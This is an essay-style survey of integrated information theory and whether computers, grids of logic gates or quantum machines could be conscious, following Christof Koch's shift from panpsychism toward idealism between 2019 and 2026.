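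It matters which of Tononi and Koch's rules excludes the computer. If the whole machine has a Φ of exactly zero, like the computer with 117 gates, it has no experience of its own, even without the exclusion postulate. But in 2015 Tononi and Koch expected only that a large computer would break down into mini-complexes, which is compatible with a small positive Φ for the whole, like the 0.03 of their five weakly connected complexes. In that case, only the exclusion postulate rules out a faint experience for the whole machine. Critics consider that postulate poorly supported, so a panpsychist could reject it and insist that a laptop is conscious, but could hardly claim that its experience is like ours.

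Another objection, which is correct, is that IIT still puts experiences inside the computer. The registers and the clock have a Φ above zero, so the claim that computers are not conscious is accurate only for computers as wholes. Tononi and colleagues call their example "just an aggregate of 'dust'", but their theory implies that the specks feel something. The phrase "next to nothing" already allowed for this. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, the 2023 statement of the theory, includes a similar qualification. It describes computers that could emulate any human function without experiencing anything, "or at least anything resembling" human experience.

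This concession doesn't support the idea that a simulated person would be conscious. When a simulated patient complains of toothache, the computer's clock has the same trivial experience as when the computer is adding up a column of figures, and no part of the machine feels a toothache.

### What counts as an element

So far the elements have been transistors or logic gates, but one could choose larger ones, just as Tononi and Koch think the elements of human consciousness are probably neurons and not molecules. In a note to the preprint, they imagined treating each computer on the Internet as a single element that sends a signal while it is on, and whose chance of being on depends on how many signals it receives. They wrote that such a network could in principle have a high Φ, although the Internet does not work that way. If the elements are transistors, they expected no large complex within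 any one computer, "let alone across connected computers".

The answer therefore depends on the choice of elements, and IIT's rule is to choose the ones that give the highest Φ. Tononi and colleagues add that a large element must itself be irreducible. A computer like the one with 117 gates would seem to fail this test, because its Φ is zero. If so, the network that Tononi and Koch imagined in 2014 could not be conscious when built from such computers. The theory would then rule out more machines than before, although nothing new had been learned about them.

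In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) argues against some of IIT's advocates with a thought experiment in which the choice of elements also matters. He takes them to hold that human-level AI on conventional hardware is "necessarily not conscious", a stronger claim than Tononi and Koch's "likely". In the basic version of the experiment, artificial substitutes gradually replace a person's neurons, and the person behaves as before.

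The implications of IIT here seem to depend on what replaces the neurons. If each substitute is a circuit that physically works like a neuron, the person ends up with a neuromorphic brain and may be as conscious as before. If each is a tiny digital computer that calculates what the neuron would have done, it may not qualify as an element. The person's experience could then break up into fragments while the person kept saying nothing had changed. Someone who already accepts that behaviour is no guide to consciousness can accept this, though many people will find it hard to believe. Shanahan does not reject IIT outright, and thinks we must wait for human-level AI before deciding whether to call it conscious.

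### A conscious grid

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, notes that on any definition like Tononi's, a thermostat will have a small Φ. He is more troubled by how easy it is to make Φ large. His example uses XOR gates, circuits that switch on when exactly one of their two inputs is on. A large number of them wired into an expander graph, a network that can't be split into two sizeable parts without cutting many connections, will have a very high Φ.

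Tononi replied that such a network would be conscious. According to Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Tononi volunteered that the special wiring was unnecessary, because a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious too.

Aaronson puts the Φ of a square grid of n gates at about √n, because Φ depends on where the system is easiest to divide. A grid of a million gates has 1,000 on each side, so cutting it in half means severing about 1,000 connections, and its Φ is about 1,000. With 100 million gates, Φ would be about 10,000. An expander graph can have a higher Φ, close to n. But if the gates form a single line, severing one connection divides them however long the line is, so Φ stays near a small constant.

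For Tononi and Koch, any complex with a Φ above zero has some experience, so Aaronson isn't quite right to conclude that the line of gates would not be conscious even by IIT's standards. The contrast between the line and a square is still awkward for them. Arranging the same gates in a square could raise the amount of experience from almost none to as much as one likes, yet the square would do nothing that anybody would call thinking. *IIT 4.0* allows for an even stranger case, in which a system that has settled into a fixed state and does nothing may still be experiencing "pure presence".

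Tononi is at least consistent in accepting that the grid is conscious, since he holds that intelligent behaviour is no guide to experience. But he can then no longer appeal to the intuition that mere circuitry feels nothing, and his verdict on computers depends on how engineers currently wire them. If a manufacturer added a physical grid of XOR gates to an ordinary processor, the chip would, according to IIT, contain a complex with a high Φ, whatever program it was running. The grid's experience would have nothing to do with the program, and simulating the grid in software would not have the same effect.

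In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) reads IIT as a liberal theory, under which some of today's AI systems are a little conscious and people could easily build others as conscious as they wanted. He is right about future designs, especially since he counts neuromorphic and quantum computers as AI. His claim about current systems is harder to reconcile with the work of Findlay and colleagues, who attribute the little experiences to registers and clocks, not to the system as a whole.

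Schwitzgebel also mentions Koch's support for IIT, including its "liberal implications for the pervasiveness of consciousness", in a passage arguing that many leading experts take near-term AI consciousness seriously. Koch does believe that consciousness is widespread, but he also co-wrote the 2024 paper, so his views give little support to the case for conscious digital computers. Tononi's views would give even less. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) cites a *Nature* article from the same year that he wrote with the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Ned Block, "Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be".

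### A panpsychist case against digital minds

Arvan and Maley argue that panpsychism, contrary to the usual expectation, counts against conscious digital machines. They start from constitutive micropsychism, the common form of panpsychism, which holds that tiny experiences, or precursors of experience, belong to basic physical properties such as charge and together make up experiences like ours. On this view, someone who sees an orange has a stable, coherent experience only because their brain combines the tiny experiences in an orderly way. They argue that a digital computer cannot combine them in this way.

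Their reason is the difference between analog and digital representation. In an analog thermometer, the column of liquid is taller when the temperature is higher. When a digital thermometer changes from 72 to 73, the numerals stay the same size. Brains seem to be at least partly analog, since neurons in the inner ear fire faster as a sound gets louder, and the experience becomes louder too. In a typical digital computer, each circuit element is at either five volts or zero, whether the computer is representing a colour, a sound or a feeling. If experience belongs to physical magnitudes, the computer has only one magnitude, which switches on and off. It might output the words "I see a yellow banana", but its experience would be like the static on an old television.

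Arvan and Maley recognise that their conclusion goes further than Koch's. Koch makes an exception for neuromorphic machines, but on their argument such a machine would have the same problem if it were digital. They add that IIT may be false, because integrating information would not be enough without the right kind of analog processing.

Arvan and Maley present all this as conditional on panpsychism, and they admit that nobody knows how brains combine tiny experiences. This gap weakens their case. A neuron that fires faster produces more spikes per second, but its electrons don't gain charge, and a firing rate is not a basic physical property. If a firing rate can somehow make an experience louder, Arvan and Maley need to explain why a large pattern of voltages cannot. They can point out that the firing rate rises with the loudness of the sound and a string of binary digits does not. But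 that is a fact about neurons and circuits, and their argument needs a fact about the basic properties to which the tiny experiences belong.

*Non-analogical panpsychism*, a reply to Arvan and Maley's article, questions the distinction between analog and digital and stresses the user's role in drawing it. An engineer can treat a voltage as a digit or as a quantity. If the difference depends entirely on the user, it can hardly determine whether the machine has experiences. Searle had argued much the same about information. Arvan and Maley have the reasonable answer that the liquid in a thermometer rises with the temperature whether or not anyone reads it.

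Koch would reject Arvan and Maley's starting point, because under the exclusion postulate a conscious brain contains no tiny experiences to put in order. He agrees with them that conventional computers are not conscious, but his reasons are incompatible with theirs.

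## Koch's views from 2019 to 2026: from panpsychism towards idealism

In 2012 Koch called integrated information theory "an elaborate version of panpsychism". By 2024 he was telling an interviewer that the theory is not panpsychism, and by 2026 he had become sympathetic to idealism, the view that mind is fundamental and the physical world depends on it. His list of conscious systems changed much less than his description of his position.

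### Beautiful but barren

Koch set out his position in his 2019 book, *The Feeling of Life Itself*. The MIT Press Reader published an adapted extract, *Is Consciousness Everywhere?*, in March 2021. In the extract, Koch points out that the bacterium *E. coli* contains several million proteins, and that nobody has fully modelled anything so complex. He argues that such a system probably has some causal power over itself, and therefore "a tiny glow of experience", which ends when the cell falls apart. He adds that an atom might have an experience barely above zero.

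Koch admits that with cells and atoms he has "entered the realm of pure speculation", but gives three reasons for doing so. One is that powerful theories make predictions far outside the domain they were built for, as relativity did when it implied that time passes differently for a fast traveller. But physicists believe this about time because they have since measured it with clocks, and nobody has a comparable instrument for measuring an atom's experience. He also finds it elegant that mind should not appear abruptly, and quotes Leibniz's maxim that nature makes no leaps. This fits IIT badly, because Koch and Tononi had predicted that if a surgeon gradually weakened the connection between the halves of a brain, one mind would suddenly become two. His last reason is that the conclusion agrees with panpsychism, an ancient school of thought, but this agreement is not evidence for the conclusion.

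He did not think this made him a panpsychist. He repeats the complaint from his 2015 paper with Tononi that panpsychism's beauty is barren, and says that IIT, unlike panpsychism, is a scientific theory. He is harsher about idealism, which he says "has nothing productive to say about the physical world" because idealists think that world is a figment of the mind. Mind Matters (2021) quotes the end of the extract, where Koch writes that two kinds of causal power are enough to explain everything in the universe: the power of things to affect one another, which physicists study, and the power of a system over itself, which is experience.

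Koch wrote about panpsychism twice more in 2021. Closer to Truth's *Koch Compares Integrated Information Theory with Panpsychism* quotes his paper in the Journal of Consciousness Studies, where he admits to "a secret crush on the singular beauty of panpsychism". He objects that panpsychism, like every other "-ism", has not led to a sustained research programme with new experiments. In August, in his MIT Technology Review essay *Is everything in the world a little bit conscious?* (Koch, 2021), he asked whether panpsychism could be tested empirically and answered, "Surprisingly, perhaps it can", because IIT shares many, but not all, of its features.

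Evidence for IIT supports panpsychism only where the two agree, and they agree mainly about very simple systems, which can't report anything. Researchers can test claims about people, such as which part of the cortex matters for consciousness, but a classical panpsychist has no reason to take a side on these.

### "Panpsychist commitments"

In *Panpsychism again?* (Why Evolution Is True, November 2021), the biologist Jerry Coyne criticised IIT as a panpsychic "theory", with scare quotes around the second word. Koch had claimed that IIT makes testable predictions, but Coyne said he had not seen any.

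The charge became much more prominent in September 2023, when 124 scholars posted an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience, as Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* reported. Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023) reproduces the main passage. The signatories wrote that, under IIT, an inactive grid of logic gates could be more conscious than a human. They added that brain tissue grown in a dish and human foetuses at very early stages would probably be conscious, as would plants on some interpretations. Given the theory's "panpsychist commitments", they thought it should be labelled pseudoscience until researchers could test it as a whole and not just the parts it shares with other theories. Koch's book also lists bacteria and perhaps atoms as conscious.

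The complaint about partial tests was a response to a large experiment that Koch had helped to plan. Fourteen laboratories compared IIT with global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Supporters of IIT predicted that the neural basis of consciousness would be at the back of the cortex, while their rivals predicted the front. In a 2024 interview, Koch said that two of the three experiments clearly favoured the back. He was more cautious in 2025, when he said that neither theory was totally correct. The signatories' complaint had some merit, because even clear evidence for the back of the cortex would not have shown whether a grid of logic gates is conscious.

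However, they were wrong to blame panpsychism. The grid is conscious under IIT because it has the kind of causal structure that the theory identifies with experience. Negro shows that an emergentist can accept IIT, and one who did would also have to accept that the grid is conscious. A classical panpsychist could hold that the particles in the grid have experience but the grid itself does not. In *Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time*, Sanfey (2024) makes the same mistake by treating the objection to the grid as an objection to all panpsychist theories.

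Sanfey also describes a better argument against IIT, which Doerig and colleagues call the unfolding argument. It relies on the feed-forward networks that, according to IIT, could behave like a person without experiencing anything. Experimenters learn about other people's experience from their outputs, mainly speech and button presses. Such a network would produce the same outputs, so no experiment of this kind could confirm that it lacks experience. Doerig and colleagues conclude that any theory identifying consciousness with causal structure is either false or outside science.

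By March 2025 the critics had hardened their position. In *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?*, published in Nature Neuroscience, IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and Cheng (2025) argued that IIT's core claims are "untestable even in principle". Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied in the same journal with *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, arguing that the theory accounts for consciousness in objective, testable terms and has decades of mathematical and empirical work behind it. They saw the attack as a sign of crisis among functionalists, who start from what a system does, whereas IIT is a "consciousness-first" approach. In The New York Times, Zimmer (2025) quoted their verdict that the original letter "had much fervor and little fact".

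Parts of IIT could fail a test, as its defenders say. If people under anaesthesia had a higher Φ than people who are awake, that would be strong evidence against the theory. But the critics are right that no such test can check what IIT implies about the grid. Functionalists also have no independent way to check their verdicts on silent machines, yet the critics did not call functionalism pseudoscience.

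### Denying the label

Koch's next book, *Then I Am Myself the World*, came out in 2024. In *What Counts as Consciousness*, a Nautilus interview about the book, reprinted by Big Think, the interviewer asked whether IIT involves a commitment to panpsychism. Koch answered, "It's not panpsychism." He said panpsychists think a table or a fork is conscious, whereas under IIT a table isn't, because it has no causal power over itself. He allowed that the two views share some intuitions, including that consciousness comes in degrees and that it may feel a little bit like something to be a bacterium.

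This denial depends heavily on how one defines panpsychism. In 2019 Koch had used much the same broad definition as Mørch, under which IIT counts as panpsychism if atoms have a trace of experience, as Koch thought they might. IIT fails the 2024 test, but so do the views of most panpsychists, who don't believe that tables are conscious. The physicist Sean Carroll gave a better description in his March 2025 interview, *Christof Koch on Consciousness and Integrated Information*, where he introduced Koch as "not quite a panpsychist" but "panpsychist adjacent".

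Elsewhere in the Nautilus interview, Koch said that, according to IIT, consciousness is what fundamentally exists, because only consciousness exists for itself. A person in dreamless sleep has a body that other people can see, but does not exist for themselves. Koch called this existence for others "derivative". This was a more substantial change to his view, because in 2019 he had treated the power of things to affect one another as an ingredient of reality alongside consciousness, and now he treated it as dependent on consciousness.

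There were earlier signs of this. The philosopher Matthew Owen noticed that the 2019 book already treats consciousness as fundamental. In *Conscious Matter and Matters of Conscience*, Owen also objects to the book's claim that an experience is identical to a causal structure in the brain. Owen argues that people know their own experiences directly, so if the claim were true, they would also know the causal structure of their brains directly. This doesn't follow, since people knew water for millennia without knowing that it was H₂O. Owen suggests instead that the causal structure is the way it is because of the experience, and thinks from conversations with Koch that this is closer to what Koch believes. If so, Koch already took mind to be more fundamental than matter.

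Still, one can accept that only consciousness exists for itself without being an idealist. A stone doesn't exist for itself, but it could exist even if there were no minds. An idealist has to deny this, but IIT gives no reason to deny it.

### Koch's case for idealism

Koch's reasons for taking idealism seriously come mostly from outside IIT. The Bial Foundation (2026), in *Consciousness: can science explain the experience of being?*, announced his talk at its April symposium in Porto and listed three of them: the failure to explain experience physically, the trouble physicists have in defining what is real, and extraordinary experiences such as mystical states. According to the announcement, Koch wanted scientists to reconsider "idealism or panpsychism". The foundation's own description of IIT is "a scientific formulation of panpsychism". Koch had used almost the same words in 2009, but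 by 2024 he was rejecting them.

In August, *What if The Brain Doesn't Create Consciousness?* (Öz, 2026), a ScienceAlert article, reported that Koch was drawing on analytic idealism, a modern form of idealism that the philosopher Bernardo Kastrup developed. On this view, the brain filters or shapes consciousness but does not produce it. Koch accepts that injuries and anaesthetics can alter or abolish awareness. That evidence doesn't show whether the brain produces consciousness or filters it, since damage could leave a person unconscious in either case. This also makes the filter theory hard to test, and Koch says in an unpublished essay that the most important task is to turn these insights into "empirically testable hypotheses".

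The essay describes an experience Koch had alone on a beach, when the boundary between himself and the world seemed to dissolve. He writes that it "flipped my view of reality" and gave him a view of "Mind-at-Large", Aldous Huxley's name for a universal consciousness. According to Öz, Koch is careful not to present this as scientific evidence. In Beshara Magazine's *Christof Koch: The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2026), an interview from September, he treats it as a kind of knowledge, comparing it to what Bertrand Russell called knowledge by acquaintance, which comes from experiencing a thing directly, but he adds that he could be deluding himself.

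IIT offers a more modest explanation of Koch's experience on the beach. If an experience is a causal structure in the brain, then an experience without a boundary between self and world is a structure that lacks that distinction. Koch's brain could have entered such a state whether or not a universal mind exists. He knew the experience directly, but the existence of Mind at Large is a further inference.

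The argument from physics is also inconclusive. Koch describes entangled particles, whose measured states remain correlated across any distance, and says that some physicists deny that certain properties have definite values before something observes them. But he acknowledges that physicists still debate whether the observer must be conscious or could be any large object. If it could be any large object, the strangeness of quantum mechanics doesn't imply that reality is mental.

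Koch's first reason, that nobody has explained experience in physical terms, supports panpsychism equally well. He also has not said how he now views his own objection from 2019, that idealists have nothing productive to say about the physical world.

### Whirlpools in an ocean

Panpsychists and idealists both regard mind as fundamental. Panpsychists typically start with many physical things that each have a little experience, so they have to explain how small minds make up a large one. Idealists like Kastrup start with a single large mind and have to explain why there seem to be many separate ones.

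Koch borrows Kastrup's answer that individual minds have become dissociated from the universal one. He told Beshara Magazine that a person is like a whirlpool in an ocean, which lasts for some decades and then dissolves back into the water. The combination problem does not arise, because nothing has to combine. But a whirlpool is just water moving in a circle, and its boundary is vague, whereas the boundary between two people's minds is sharp, since one can have a headache that the other doesn't feel. Calling this "dissociation" doesn't explain why the boundary exists.

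Early in the interview, Koch said that the three people in the conversation were each conscious but did not form an "uber-consciousness". Richard Gault, one of the interviewers, later challenged this by asking whether Mind at Large was exactly that. Koch replied that people are dissociated from it and can reach it only in special circumstances.

That reply doesn't reconcile Mind at Large with the exclusion postulate, under which overlapping systems cannot all be conscious. If Mind at Large is a physical system that includes people's brains, then either it has an experience of its own or the people do, but not both. If it is not a physical system, Φ is not defined for it and IIT doesn't cover its consciousness, even though the theory identifies every experience with the causal structure of a physical system. When the other interviewer, Nikos Yiangou, raised the possibility that Mind at Large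 needs no physical basis, Koch said there was no agreement and talked about a conference on mystical experience.

### Chairs, bees and language models

Gault suggested that Koch was sympathetic to Kastrup's idealism, and Koch agreed. Gault then suggested that Koch had moved away from panpsychism, since he restricts consciousness to systems with the right integration. "So I don't think my chair is conscious," Koch replied. He said that elementary particles perhaps have some very primitive consciousness, but that putting many of them together does not make a conscious object. He thinks it feels like something to be a fly or a bee, and that it may feel like something to be a single cell.

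This list matches his 2019 list, apart from small changes in confidence. Idealism alone could hardly have produced it, because if everything exists within one universal mind, the chair and the bee both do. An idealist needs a further rule to explain why the bee has a consciousness of its own and the chair doesn't. Koch's rule is still integration. He says that an individual consciousness lasts only as long as the system keeps its integrated structure, which is what he said about the bacterium in 2019. His idealism adds an account of where consciousness goes when that structure breaks down, but doesn't help determine which structures have it.

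Koch has also kept his view of machines. Öz's report paraphrases him as saying that future AI systems might become conscious, though not merely by becoming more intelligent. A month later he was blunter, telling Beshara Magazine that digital machines running in the cloud "will never feel like anything", and that people who upload their minds to such machines would "upload themselves into nothingness". He had recently recorded a podcast with an avatar running on one of Anthropic's Claude models, which he found eerie and more eloquent than himself. This did not change his mind, because he does not consider eloquence evidence of experience. He still makes an exception for neuromorphic hardware.

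Koch has become more hopeful about quantum computers. In 2024 he mentioned them as a possible route to human-level consciousness, and in September 2026 he said he suspected they "may well be conscious" because their hardware is so different. He did not give a value of Φ for any quantum computer. Separately, he co-wrote a paper with Hartmut Neven, head of Google's quantum computing group, on the conjecture that quantum processes create conscious experience. In *The Passions of Christof Koch*, a page on his website, he says the conjecture is "unlikely to be true" given what he knows about warm, wet brains.
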